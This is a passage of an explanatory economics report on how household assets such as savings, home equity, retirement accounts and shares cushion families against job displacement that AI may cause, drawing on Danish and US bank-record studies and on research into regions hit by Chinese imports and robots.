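# Which household assets cushion people against AI-driven labor market shocks

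## What makes an asset a cushion, and who owns which assets

Household assets are the things of value a family owns, such as money in the bank, a home, a pension, shares or a business. Families build them up partly for fear of losing a wage. Displacement is economists' term for losing a job, or a large part of its tasks, to technology or competition through no fault of the worker. Automation and imports have displaced factory workers for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) may do the same to office workers. How badly a family fares after displacement depends partly on what it owns.

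According to the US Census Bureau's *Wealth of Households* (2026), wealth is "a source of liquidity to pay expenses and bills" in hardships such as unemployment. This is true of a savings account, but much less so of a house with a large mortgage or a pension that pays nothing until its owner turns 60. A household's cushion is therefore only the part of its wealth that can pay its bills after a loss of earnings.

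### How large the loss is and how long it lasts

A layoff can leave a worker without a job for a few months while they look for another at similar pay. It can also permanently lower their pay if the next job is worse. Savings that would easily cover a few months without work may make little difference to a permanent loss of pay.

Research on past layoffs suggests that a permanent fall in earnings is common. Manning and Aguirre (2026) review this research in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* and report that displaced workers' earnings losses can last more than a decade. Among the studies they cite, Davis and von Wachter (2011) found losses lasting up to 20 years for workers who had been with their employer for a long time. Couch and Placzek (2010) found that older workers lost more than twice as much as younger ones. Kletzer and Fairlie (2003) found that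 young displaced men earned 18.3 percent less at first and 9.1 percent less after five years. On a $60,000 salary, that is a loss of about $915 a month at first and $455 a month after five years.

How well displaced workers' earnings recover depends heavily on their next job. Neffke and colleagues (2024), also in that review, found that people who moved into more demanding occupations caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while people who moved into less demanding ones never did. Findings on education conflict. Braga (2018) estimated wage losses of 20 percent for workers with a bachelor's degree and 3 percent for high school dropouts, whereas Athey and colleagues (2024), using Swedish data, found smaller losses among the better educated. The conflict matters for AI because the jobs with the highest AI exposure (the share of a job's tasks that AI could do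 or speed up, which does not predict job loss) tend to require education beyond high school. All of these estimates come from plant closures, mass layoffs and recessions, and nobody yet has ten years of earnings records for people who lost work to AI.

Having money to live on lets people search longer for a job, but it is doubtful that the longer search leads to better pay. Card and colleagues (2007) found that severance pay worth two months of earnings lengthened the search but produced no economically significant gain in wages. A cushion therefore mostly gives workers time, which is what someone between two similar jobs needs. A worker whose whole occupation has shrunk may use up that time and still face lower pay, and then the family has to spend less or find other income.

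### Four kinds of asset, four tests

Liquid wealth is cash, deposits and securities that a household can spend within days at little cost. Net liquid wealth subtracts short-term debts, such as credit card balances, and is the more accurate measure for anyone with card debt. Home equity is the value of a home minus the mortgage still owed on it. A defined-benefit pension promises a set income and depends on the sponsor or its insurer being able to pay. A defined-contribution pension, such as a US 401(k), is a personal retirement account whose value depends on its investments. Business equity is ownership of firms, including listed shares, a stake in one's employer and a business one runs. Listed shares in an ordinary brokerage account also count as liquid wealth, since their owner can sell them in a day.

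Four tests help in judging any of these as a cushion.

An asset's value as a cushion depends first on its size relative to the income lost. Ten thousand dollars can replace a much larger share of lost income for a family whose second earner has lost a part-time job than for one whose only earner has lost a full-time job.

Assets also differ in how quickly and cheaply they can be turned into cash. A bank balance is available immediately and costs nothing to use. Selling a home can take months and involves agents' fees. Borrowing more against a home, known as home equity extraction, is quicker, but the lender must agree and may well refuse an applicant who has just lost a job.

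Shared risk is the chance that an asset loses value just when its owner loses work. A shop owner whose business fails, for example, loses both her job and the asset. Owning stock in one's employer carries a milder form of this risk. Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell nearly 12 percent while shares of the chip maker Nvidia fell 47.5 percent, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*. An Nvidia employee with all her savings in the company's stock would have lost far more than one with an index fund, even if both kept their jobs. Homes carry shared risk through the local economy. Jake Krimmel, an economist at the property site Realtor.com, told Carbonaro that when share prices and house prices move together, the cause is usually some outside force or changes in the job market. Athey and colleagues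 found that Swedish workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more after displacement than workers in dense areas, and it seems likely that a house in a sparsely populated area is also harder to sell when a main employer leaves. AI could add a different kind of shared risk by changing the value of shares, homes and pensions at the same time as it changes jobs.

The last test is whether using the asset also takes away something else the family needs. Spending a bank balance only reduces the balance. Selling a home means moving, perhaps away from a school or from the town where the jobs are. Emptying a retirement account at 45 reduces income at 70.

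### Months of cover

The first three tests fit into one formula:

months of cover = cash obtainable after price falls, taxes and fees ÷ (monthly spending − remaining income)

A hypothetical family spends $4,500 a month. After one earner is laid off, the other's pay and some unemployment benefits bring in $3,000 a month, leaving a gap of $1,500. The family has $6,000 in the bank, $60,000 in a retirement account, and a $300,000 home with a $180,000 mortgage. An early withdrawal from the retirement account loses 22 percent to a 10 percent penalty and a 12 percent income tax, and selling the home costs 6 percent of its price. These rates are assumptions, and a real family's would differ.

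| Asset | Cash obtainable | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | $6,000 | 4 |
| Retirement account | $46,800 | 31 |
| Retirement account after a 12 percent fall in shares | $41,200 | 27 |
| Home, sold at today's price | $102,000 | 68 |
| Home, sold after a 10 percent fall in prices | $73,800 | 49 |

The figures are most misleading for the home, which looks like the best cushion by a wide margin. A 10 percent fall in its price cuts the cash from a sale by 28 percent, because the family still owes the same mortgage. A fall of about 36 percent would leave nothing from the sale. The family would also need somewhere to live. If renting a similar place costs $500 a month more than the mortgage payment did, the monthly gap widens from $1,500 to $2,000 and the $102,000 lasts 51 months instead of 68.

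For the retirement account, the formula leaves out the growth lost by withdrawing early. If the earner is 45 and leaves the $60,000 invested, it would grow to about $131,000 by age 65, assuming a real return of 4 percent. Withdrawing it now brings in $46,800.

Most mid-career workers can't get any cash from a defined-benefit pension. But an older worker who has reached the pension's payout age can count it as remaining income in the formula, which shrinks the gap. A pension of $900 a month would cut this family's gap to $600, and the $6,000 in the bank would then last ten months instead of four.

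Now suppose the $1,500 monthly gap comes from a permanent fall in pay. Over ten years the family would be short by $180,000. Selling the home and emptying both accounts would bring in $154,800 at today's prices, enough for about eight and a half years (interest aside). A family with fairly ordinary assets can get through a long spell of unemployment, but it cannot replace a third of its income for a decade and must eventually cut its spending.

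### Who holds what

The best evidence on American families' assets is the Survey of Consumer Finances, for which the US Federal Reserve interviews families every three years. The 2025 wave came out in October 2026. Most families' incomes and net worth rose moderately after 2022, but "an increasing subset of families" seemed to be under financial stress, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Median net worth, the figure for the middle family, was $216,100, according to Fed tables cited in Liu's *55 Net Worth & Wealth Statistics Every American Should Know*. That was 2.5 percent more than in 2022 after inflation. The mean was $1,232,000 because a few very rich families pull it up.

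Net worth includes the home, the retirement account and usually the car, so it is not the same as a cushion. The survey's headline figures don't show how quickly people could spend it.

Even so, the differences between groups are too large for that to matter much. The sharpest is between owners and renters. *Homeowners Are Worth $458,900. Renters Are Worth $10,600* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that the median homeowner family had a net worth of $458,900 and the median renter family $10,600. Owners had gained 6 percent since 2022, while renters had lost 7 percent. About two thirds of families own their home, and the median owner's equity was $230,000. Owners also earn about twice as much as renters ($108,900 against $50,300), so the home explains only part of the difference. If the median renter family had the same $1,500 monthly gap as the invented household, its entire net worth would last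 seven months, assuming it could spend everything, including the value of its car.

Households below the median own very little wealth. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 percent of households held 31.7 percent of all wealth, the next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, the next 40 percent held 29.4 percent and the bottom half held 2.5 percent, according to Wealth in America, a site that republishes the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts. The Fed builds these accounts by combining national balance sheets with the holdings that families report in the Survey of Consumer Finances, as the New York Fed's *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* (2026) explain, so they are not an independent check on the survey. The bottom quarter's median net worth may have fallen 56 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables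 Disagree* (2026). This is a blog's reading of the Fed's tables, but it agrees with the Fed's own remark about stress. Since the 2022 figure was $3,500, as HumbleDollar noted, a fall of that size would leave the typical family in the group with about $1,700 in 2025 dollars. Over the same three years, Black families' median wealth fell by a quarter to $36,800, while white families' median rose to $332,100, according to DeSilver's *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (2026).

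Wealth also rises steeply with age. In Liu's figures, the median is $33,000 for households under 35, $156,000 at 35 to 44, $255,000 at 45 to 54 and $411,000 at 55 to 64. The highest median, $504,000, belongs to the 18 million households whose head is 75 or older, up 37 percent in three years, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. The median for households under 35 fell 23 percent, according to FitzGerald (2026) in *Why Under-35s Saw Their Median Net Worth Drop 23%*. Urban Institute researchers Choi and Walsh (2026), in *Young Adults Hold a Shrinking Share of the Nation’s Wealth*, put young adults' share of national wealth at 2 percent and seniors' at 46 percent.

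Wealth is oddly distributed for cushioning displacement, since close to half of it belongs to people who have mostly retired and have no wage to lose. Workers aged 55 to 64 also have a good deal of wealth, which is fortunate because they struggle most to find another job. Farber (2017), cited in Manning and Aguirre's review, found them 16 percentage points less likely to be reemployed than people aged 35 to 44. But much of their wealth is in homes and pensions. Young workers have the least wealth and, on most estimates, smaller losses. Many also have parents who can help. In 2025, 47 percent of adults under 30 had received help with an expense from someone outside their household in the past year, according to Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025*, and 49 percent lived with a parent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same survey. This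 support doesn't appear on young people's balance sheets, but it probably helps them more than their savings would.

Homes are the most widely held of the large assets, but older households own most of the value. People aged 70 and over held 26 percent of the country's $48 trillion in real estate wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Redfin's *The Oldest Americans Held More Real Estate Wealth Than Ever Before*. People aged 55 to 69 held another 35.3 percent and the youngest group held 12.6 percent, according to American Banker's *Oldest Americans' share of real estate wealth at record high*.

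Carbonaro reports from Gallup and Fed data that about 62 percent of US adults own shares, counting those inside retirement accounts, but the richest tenth of households hold roughly 88 percent of all stocks and mutual funds. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that only 19 percent of families own shares directly, with a typical holding of $30,000. This means that fewer than one family in ten has more than $30,000 in shares outside its retirement accounts and funds.

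For many groups, the retirement account is the main financial asset. The Employee Benefit Research Institute found that retirement assets drove the growth of families' financial wealth from 1992 to 2022, as defined-contribution plans replaced defined-benefit pensions in the private sector. Much of the middle class's savings is therefore in accounts with a penalty for early withdrawal.

Liquid wealth is the scarcest cushion. The Federal Reserve's annual household well-being survey asks adults how they would pay an unexpected $400 bill. *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026) reports that 63 percent could have covered it with cash or its equivalent in October 2025. The rest would have had to borrow, sell something or leave the bill unpaid. In the invented household, $400 covers the gap for eight days.

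Denmark offers a comparison, though of how families use their money rather than how much they have. Andersen and colleagues (2023), cited by Manning and Aguirre, found that Danish households cut their spending by 30 percent of the income they lost after displacement. The households covered the rest through self-insurance, meaning everything a household does itself to keep spending up when income falls. Half of that came from liquid balances, so a family that lost 100 kroner drew about 35 from its accounts. Few Americans in the bottom half of the wealth distribution could do that for long, and they also have less public support, because Danish unemployment insurance is generous by US standards.

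## What bank and tax records show people use after losing a job

The Danish figures come from a kind of event study that became possible once economists could read bank accounts alongside tax records. Researchers find the month in which each person's wages stop, line up the households on that month, and track their income, spending and saving for a year or two before and after.

The researcher compares the change in each household's spending after a layoff with the change in similar households that did not lose a job that month. This separates the effect of the layoff from that of other changes at the time, such as in prices or a recession. If the comparison households cut their spending by 1 percent in March 2012, and the households that had just lost a job cut theirs by 7 percent, the layoff accounts for 6 percentage points of the cut.

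### Two years in Danish accounts

Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, linked accounts at Danske Bank, which more than a third of Danish adults use, to government registers of wages, benefits, mortgages and couples for 2009 to 2016. They dated each job loss from the payroll register and used the register of couples to add up both partners' accounts. Their main sample is 10,002 people born between 1950 and 1979 who had worked steadily for at least 18 months, whose wages then stopped, and who drew benefits around that time. People stay in the sample when they find new work, so the results describe the two years after a job loss and not only the time out of work. The study compares them with people in the same sample who lost their jobs at a different date, because they are probably more alike than people who lose a job and people who never do.

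Any income a household loses has to turn up somewhere else in its accounts:

lost income = cut in spending + fall in net saving + partner's extra pay + transfers and other income + lower debt payments

Andersen and colleagues estimated each term separately. The estimates add up to 100.7 percent of the loss, so no large source of money is missing.

If the Danish averages applied to a household with $4,000 a month after tax, it would lose about $27,700 in wages from five months before the job loss to 24 months after it. Public benefits would replace $18,200 of that, leaving a gap of about $9,400. To cover the gap, the household would put $4,600 less into its accounts (or take that much out) and spend $2,900 less. It would also get $900 from relatives, friends and other sources, the partner would earn $600 more, and the couple would pay $400 less on its debts.

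The table gives these responses as shares of the income loss that remains after benefits. "Ample" liquid wealth means at least two months of household income, measured about two years earlier. The rows do not add up to exactly 100 because the researchers estimated each entry separately.

| Group | Spending cuts | Lower net saving in liquid wealth | Transfers and other income | Partner's pay | Lower debt payments |
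|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 49% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Little liquid wealth | 41% | 31% | 22% | 6% | 5% |
| Ample liquid wealth | 11% | 65% | −2% | 8% | 7% |
| Under 47 | 46% | 27% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| Over 47 | 22% | 64% | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Households handled 70 percent of the income loss without cutting spending. Liquid wealth accounted for 49 of those 70 percentage points, more than any other source. This includes both money that families withdrew from their accounts and money that they stopped adding to them. In the month of the job loss, most of it came from withdrawals, but in later months a growing share came from reduced saving. A family that had been saving 2,000 kroner a month can lose that much monthly income and keep both its balance and its standard of living, at least for a while.

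Home equity replaced almost none of the lost income. About 63 percent of the sample owned a home and Denmark has a well-developed mortgage market, but Andersen and colleagues found no rise in home equity extraction after job loss. A few owners switched to interest-only or adjustable-rate loans, and lower mortgage payments covered less than 3 percent of the lost income. In the US, DeFusco and Mondragon (2020) found that many unemployed owners wanted to refinance but could not because they had no job. The main Danish sample excludes anyone who bought or sold property, including families that sold their homes to get by, but adding these households back barely changed the results.

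Partners helped mostly through the wages they were already earning. Single people lost 3.6 months of household income after benefits, while people in couples lost 1.5 months. Partners also took on a little extra work, but this came from those who already had jobs, as the share of partners in work did not rise.

The spending cuts lowered households' living standards, though modestly. Total spending fell by 6 percent at the time of the job loss and then stayed 4 to 5 percent below its old level. Households kept paying for utilities but spent much less at restaurants and bars. Grocery spending fell by about as much as total spending. White-collar workers, who get at least three months' notice in Denmark, began cutting back as early as five months before their pay stopped.

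These averages have wide margins of error. The 49 percent for liquid wealth has a standard error of 12 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. For the 5,224 people with no account at another bank, liquid wealth and spending cuts each covered a little under 40 percent. A fair estimate of liquid wealth's share is two fifths to a half.

The differences between groups are also imprecise, but they are in the expected direction. Households with little liquid wealth cut their spending by 41 percent of the lost income, compared with 11 percent for those with ample liquid wealth. People under 47 lost less income than older people because they earned more from new jobs, but they cut their spending by much more because they had less in the bank.

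How much of this applies in other countries depends on how their benefits compare with Denmark's. Members of the Danish unemployment insurance system receive 90 percent of their old wage for up to two years, capped at around $3,000 a month. Because of the cap, a single person on the average wage gets 62 percent of it after three months out of work, against an average of 57 percent across the OECD group of mostly rich countries. Danish benefits are unusual mainly for how long they last. Over the whole period, public transfers replaced two thirds of the lost wages. Net saving fell by 1.2 months of household income, equal to half of the remaining loss but only 17 percent of the lost wages. A country with shorter benefits would leave much more for savings to cover. The Danish research can't show what would happen then, because it stops following people at about the point where their benefits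 would run out.

### What happens in the US when benefits stop

Unemployment benefits in the US usually last six months, so researchers can observe what happens when they end. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used account data from Chase, a large US bank, for 182,361 households that began receiving benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. Earlier US research relied on surveys, which Ganong and Noel note have small samples and usually record a person's spending only once per spell of unemployment.

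Spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6 percent when unemployment began, about the same as the fall in total spending in Denmark. It then fell by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. Among people still out of work when benefits ran out, spending dropped by another 12 percent in a single month, more than in all the earlier months combined. Grocery spending fell by 16 percent, drugstore purchases by 15 percent and out-of-pocket medical spending by 14 percent. Most of these households kept paying their utility bills, insurance and loan installments.

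In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months at the time, the same drop came when they ended, so it is hard to attribute the drop to something else that happens in the seventh month without work.

Households with more liquid wealth relative to their spending cut back less, both when they lost the job and when their benefits ran out. But few households used savings to spread the second drop over time, which puzzled Ganong and Noel because the end of benefits is predictable. In a standard economic model, people who plan ahead put a little aside each month before a known fall in income, even if they can't borrow, so their spending declines gradually. The model produces a sudden drop only if some people give today's spending much more weight than next month's. The two economists estimate that about a third of the households reaching the end of their benefits behave this way. They also tested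 whether people cut spending because failing to find a job in the last month of benefits is bad news in itself. The monthly chance of finding work rises from 19 to 26 percent in that month, but the rise would have to be more than twice as large to explain the drop in spending.

Even a household with some savings may not make them last. Households that used up their benefits had drawn down $1,389 on average by the time payments ended, which is less than the invented family with the $1,500 gap spends in a month.

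Chase's records also miss a large share of unemployed people because they cover only those who received unemployment benefits. Fewer than 30 percent of unemployed Americans received them between 2010 and 2020, according to the Cleveland Fed's *How Insured Are Workers Against Unemployment?* (2024). Self-employed people and those who quit normally cannot claim benefits, and many eligible people never apply. In survey data from 2018 to 2023 that counted cars as liquid wealth, laid-off workers in the lower half of the income distribution who had received benefits had 2.5 times the median net liquid wealth of those who had not. Those without benefits may have spent their savings to get by, or they may have earned too little to qualify or to save. In either case, the families missing from the bank records probably cut their spending more than those in them.

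### How far American savings and credit stretch

*The Wealth of the Unemployed* (Gruber, 1999) examines how much of their lost income people could have replaced with what they owned before losing their jobs. It uses a US government survey that interviewed the same families repeatedly between 1984 and 1992, so the data are old and self-reported.

Gruber found that the median person who became unemployed had financial assets worth 5.4 weeks of take-home pay, enough to replace about half of the wages lost over the median 11-week spell without work. After counting the unemployment benefits people received, the assets could cover 73 percent of the remaining loss (about two thirds in the version Gruber published in 2001). But almost a third of people could not replace even 10 percent of their loss, and that share rose to three fifths once Gruber subtracted credit card and other unsecured debts.

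Coverage also fell steeply with the length of the spell. Among people out of work for a month or less, two thirds had more than enough to cover their loss. Among those out of work for more than a year, the median person could cover 7 percent of it. Longer spells mean more lost income, which explains part of the drop, but the people who ended up with long spells also had less money to begin with. This matters for workers in shrinking occupations, who are more likely to be out of work for more than a year.

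These figures may even be too high. About a quarter of the families gave incomplete answers about their financial assets, so the survey's staff filled in estimates. Leaving those families out cuts the coverage by about half. Gruber kept them in because better-off families are more likely to skip such questions.

The unemployed appear much better protected when all their assets, including homes and cars, are counted. Their median net worth was almost $22,000 in 1994 dollars, and three quarters of them owned enough to replace all their lost income. Most of that wealth was in their homes, and the Danish account data suggest that people seldom draw on home wealth while they are out of work.

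Credit card borrowing rises little on average after a job loss, because some people borrow more while others stop paying or pay down their debts. Ganong and Noel found that balances on Chase cards rose by only about $20 a month while people received unemployment benefits, and this borrowing paid for less than 0.5 percent of their spending. In *Can the Unemployed Borrow?*, Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips (2020) matched credit reports with earnings records from 2001 to 2008 for about 31,000 workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs in 11 US states. About a third of the workers borrowed more, a third stopped paying or paid down their debts, and a third did neither. The borrowers mostly had good credit scores before the layoff, and the defaulters mostly had poor ones.

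In the year before the layoff, workers' unused limits on credit cards, personal credit lines and home equity lines averaged 44 percent of their annual income. Lenders did not cut these limits much in the five years after the job loss. They check an applicant's income when they open a line of credit, and the borrower can then draw on it without applying again. That may help explain why a home equity line opened years earlier can be useful to someone who would not get a new mortgage today.

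Defaulting can also partly cushion a job loss, because a family that skips a card payment can spend the money on groceries, but it damages the family's credit record. In related work, Braxton and colleagues found that people borrow when their fall in earnings is temporary and default when it is permanent. If AI permanently lowers some workers' pay, their unused credit limits are therefore a poor guide to how well they will cope. Lending was also easy in the US from 2001 to 2008, and lenders might cut limits during a wave of layoffs.

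### Why people with savings search longer

In the US, a 10 percent rise in unemployment benefits lengthens unemployment by roughly 4 to 8 percent. Economists used to see this as a drawback of paying people only while they are out of work. Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, argued that much of the delay occurs because benefits give people the cash to keep looking for a job, which private savings can also do.

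A benefit check does two things at once. It gives cash to someone who has no wage, and it makes taking a job less rewarding, because the checks then stop. To separate the two, Chetty compares the benefit with two simpler changes. A lump sum that people keep whether or not they find work gives them cash and leaves the reward for working as it was. A lower wage reduces the reward for working. A higher benefit works like the lump sum and the lower wage put together:

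effect of a higher benefit on search = effect of extra cash − effect of a higher wage

The explanation starts with how much an extra dollar is worth to someone with and without a job. Call that value *e* if the person has found work and *u* if they are still looking. People search harder until the burden of any further effort would exceed the gain from getting a job. An extra dollar of cash changes that gain by *e* − *u*, an extra dollar of wages by *e*, and an extra dollar of benefits by −*u*. The benefit effect therefore equals the cash effect minus the wage effect, (*e* − *u*) − *e*.

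A household with plenty of savings can spend about the same with or without a job, so an extra dollar is worth the same to it either way and doesn't affect its job search. A higher unemployment benefit affects the search only by making a job less rewarding, an incentive effect that economists call moral hazard. A household with no savings has to cut back when the wages stop, so an extra dollar is worth much more to it during the search. Extra cash reduces the pressure to accept the first job available, which Chetty calls the liquidity effect.

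If this is right, benefits should lengthen the search mainly for people with little money. Chetty tested this on 4,560 spells of unemployment among American men between 1985 and 2000, using differences in benefits between states and over time. Among men in the poorest quarter by net liquid wealth, a 10 percent rise in benefits lowered the weekly chance of finding a job by about 7 percent. In the richer half, it had little effect. Men with a lot of home equity responded to benefits much as men with little did. Men with a mortgage responded more strongly than men without one, most of whom were renters with lower incomes. During unemployment, a mortgaged house seems to act more as an expense than as savings.

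The second test used severance pay, which is close to a pure lump sum because workers keep it when they find a job. In two surveys covering 2,441 unemployed men, those with severance pay searched for longer. Again, the difference appeared almost entirely among men whose age, pay and schooling suggested they had little wealth.

The two tests together give an estimate of how much each effect matters. Doubling the benefit lowers the chance of finding a job early in the spell by 41 percent, and severance pay lowers it by about 21 percent, half as much. The average severance payment was worth 21.4 weeks of benefits, while benefits last 26 weeks, so the comparison needs scaling up:

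0.5 × 26 ÷ 21.4 ≈ 0.6

About 60 percent of the time that benefits add to a job search is thus a liquidity effect, and the other 40 percent is an incentive effect.

The main weakness of this evidence is that firms don't offer severance pay at random. Those that offer it may employ people with specialized skills, who would take a long time to find a suitable job anyway. Chetty answers that this wouldn't explain why severance pay has no effect on better-off workers, but he concedes that low-paid workers with skills useful only to one firm might be especially likely to stay at firms that offer it. Card, Chetty and Weber found better evidence in Austria, using a rule that gives severance pay only above a certain length of service. Severance pay lengthened job searches there too. The liquidity effect is probably real, and the 60 percent is a rough estimate of its size.

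### Whether a longer search brings better pay

The evidence that savings lead to a longer job search is much stronger than the evidence that they lead to a better job. People often assume that savings lead to better jobs, because someone with money in the bank can turn down a bad offer.

In Austria, the longer search brought no economically significant gain in wages. The most favorable evidence on credit comes from the United States, where Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2023), in *How Credit Constraints Impact Job Finding Rates, Sorting & Aggregate Output*, found that a rise in credit limits worth 10 percent of a worker's previous annual pay lengthened the search by a third of a week. Those who found work earned 1.85 percent more, at firms that generally paid better. For someone who used to earn $44,000 a year, that means $4,400 of extra credit, about $280 of wages lost to the longer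 search, and $814 more a year in the new job. If the higher pay lasts, it makes up for the lost wages in about four months.

The gain from the extra credit is a good return on a few days of waiting, but it is small compared with what displaced workers lose. The young men in Kletzer and Fairlie's research lost about ten times as much in the first year.

Chao and colleagues (2022), in a working paper the Cleveland Fed cites, found a larger effect for unemployment benefits. Qualifying for them raised quarterly earnings in the next job by 10 percent. Some of that gain may come from working more hours or weeks rather than from a higher wage, and the result concerns benefits, not savings.

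In the Danish accounts, people with ample liquid wealth earned slightly less from new jobs over the two years than people with little (6.6 months of household income against 7.3). The comparison isn't fair, because the group with more money is probably older and older people take longer to find work, but it shows no sign that liquid wealth greatly raises earnings from new jobs.

Waiting may help some people find a better job match but hurt others, because their skills fade or employers come to distrust them, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

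### Ordinary layoffs and vanishing occupations

Nearly everyone in these records lost a job while other employers were still hiring for similar work. Andersen and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, although the smaller sample made those estimates much less precise. But after a mass layoff at one firm, its accountants can still apply to other firms that need accountants. None of these researchers followed people whose whole occupation had shrunk.

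Most of the cushioning in Danish families came from saving less and delaying debt payments, which brings forward spending they would otherwise have done later. Only a partner's extra pay and money from relatives and other sources brought in new money, and together they replaced about 17 percent of the lost income. In *How households self-insure against job loss*, a shorter account of the same research, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2021) infer that households largely regard a job loss as temporary. That is reasonable for most layoffs, but it would be an expensive mistake for someone whose pay had fallen for good. Even in the Danish sample, the wage gap after 24 months, when the records end, was almost half its initial size.

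The Danish sample also leaves out some people whom AI might affect. Nobody in it was under 30 when they lost their job. The main sample excludes couples who worked for the same firm, who can lose both wages at once, although including them made little difference to the results. Partners who work for different firms but in the same shrinking occupation would face a similar risk, but the researchers did not examine them separately.

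Event studies don't measure the effect of a drop in house or share prices that hits every household in the same month, because the drop also hits the comparison households and cancels out. Andersen and colleagues also counted only the money that families moved into or out of securities, not changes in the securities' value. To find out what happens when jobs and house prices fall together, economists have to compare places that a shock hit hard with places that it spared.

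## Home equity in regions hit by import competition and robots

The best-studied case is the China shock, a surge in Chinese exports that sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American factory workers lost jobs to these imports, and the losses were concentrated in towns that made goods China could now sell for less.

To measure this, researchers divide the country into commuting zones, groups of counties whose residents mostly work within the same area. They then calculate how exposed each zone was:

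exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs before the surge × growth in Chinese imports per US worker in that industry)

If Chinese furniture imports rise by $10,000 for each American furniture worker, a zone where a fifth of workers make furniture has an exposure of $2,000 per worker, and one where 2 percent do has an exposure of $200. If jobs then do worse in the more exposed zone, the imports are a likely cause, but not the only possible one. Americans might be importing more furniture because they are buying more of it, so researchers usually predict each industry's imports from China's sales to other rich countries, which don't depend on American demand. Researchers studying robots use the same formula with robots per thousand workers instead of imports, and predict American adoption from how quickly European factories adopted robots.

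Like event studies, this method misses anything that affects everyone equally, such as an equal fall in house prices in every zone.

### The jobs returned, but mostly for other people

In the best-known estimate of the job losses, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.60 percentage points. That is 600 factory jobs in a zone with 100,000 working-age people.

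*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by three of the same economists, followed the exposed zones and their workers up to 2019. Employment in these zones more than recovered after 2010, but nearly all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs there. Very little came from former factory workers moving into other industries. The zones' earlier workers mostly stayed in the labor market but did not fully recover their earnings. Autor and colleagues also found that the share of the population with a job stayed low.

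Moves both into and out of the exposed zones fell, although standard economic models predict that people will leave a place that loses its jobs. *Places versus People* reports that both kinds of move were still below normal in 2019. A typical displaced factory worker therefore grew older in the same town on lower pay, often in the same house.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) finds that robots also lowered employment and wages in the more exposed US commuting zones. Robots mostly affected different places from Chinese imports, and the correlation between the two kinds of exposure across 722 zones was about 0.05. Findings about homes in one group of places may therefore not hold in the other.

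### Owners borrowed against their homes while prices rose

*Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) studied how people in areas exposed to import competition used credit between 1999 and 2007. The data were a 5 percent sample of American credit records, which list each person's mortgages, cards and car loans but not their job or income.

Barrot and colleagues measured exposure by shipping costs. In 1998 these averaged 4.2 percent of the price of imported goods, but they ranged from under 1 percent in some industries to 20 percent in others, mainly because some goods are heavy for their value. Chinese imports gained three times as much of the US market in the industries with the lowest shipping costs as in those with the highest. A zone was thus more exposed if its factories made goods that were light for their value. Barrot and colleagues preferred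 this measure to China's sales to other rich countries because those sales predict American job losses poorly for the years after 2000.

They report effects for one standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the difference between an average zone and one more exposed than five zones in six. The number of unemployed people grew about 12 percent more in the more exposed zone. Its residents lost an average of about $2,100 of income in total between 2000 and 2007, compared with an average income of $37,500 a year at the start. Household debt grew by an extra 2 to 4 percentage points, or $470 to $950 on an average debt of $23,500. The extra debt equaled between a fifth and almost half of the lost income.

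Nearly all of the added debt was mortgage debt, with no clear effect on credit card or car loans. Existing borrowers took on more debt, while the number of new borrowers did not rise. In exposed zones, applications to refinance rose, but applications for home purchase loans and building permits did not. Lending to small businesses did not rise either, so people were probably not borrowing to start firms. This suggests that homeowners were borrowing against their home equity.

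Home equity extraction depended on house prices. Barrot and colleagues split the country at the median rate of price growth. In the half where prices rose fastest, exposure clearly increased both the chance that owners would extract equity and the amount they took. In the other half, it had no clear effect on either. Total debt still grew more in exposed places in that half, but the difference was less than half as large as where prices rose fastest.

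Fast price growth may coincide with other reasons to borrow, such as optimism about the local economy. So the researchers also split the country by how easily builders can add homes, which depends largely on steep slopes and water. Equity extraction rose with exposure only where building was hard.

These effects are small for the average resident. One standard deviation of exposure raised the chance of extracting equity at some point in the eight years by 0.4 percentage points, compared with the 47 percent of mortgage borrowers in the sample who did so. But most people in an exposed zone didn't work in the affected factories. To study affected workers more directly, Barrot and colleagues used a long-running family survey that records both industry and debts. Among 723 people in it, one standard deviation of exposure reduced income by roughly $18,000 to $21,000 over the period and increased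 debt by $7,000 to $8,500. Their spending did not clearly fall, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest cut.

This seems to contradict the Danish bank records, in which home equity extraction did not rise after people lost their jobs. But many of the American borrowers may still have had jobs, with lower pay or fewer hours, and so had a wage to report on a loan application. In the family survey, workers in exposed industries had clearly lower incomes, but the rise in their unemployment spells was not statistically significant. American lenders were also unusually generous in those years.

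### Why people borrowed to cover a lasting loss

Borrowing makes sense when income will recover. Barrot and colleagues use a textbook version of the permanent income hypothesis, the theory that people base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run. It gives a rule for how much to borrow:

extra borrowing = income shortfall × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − βρ)

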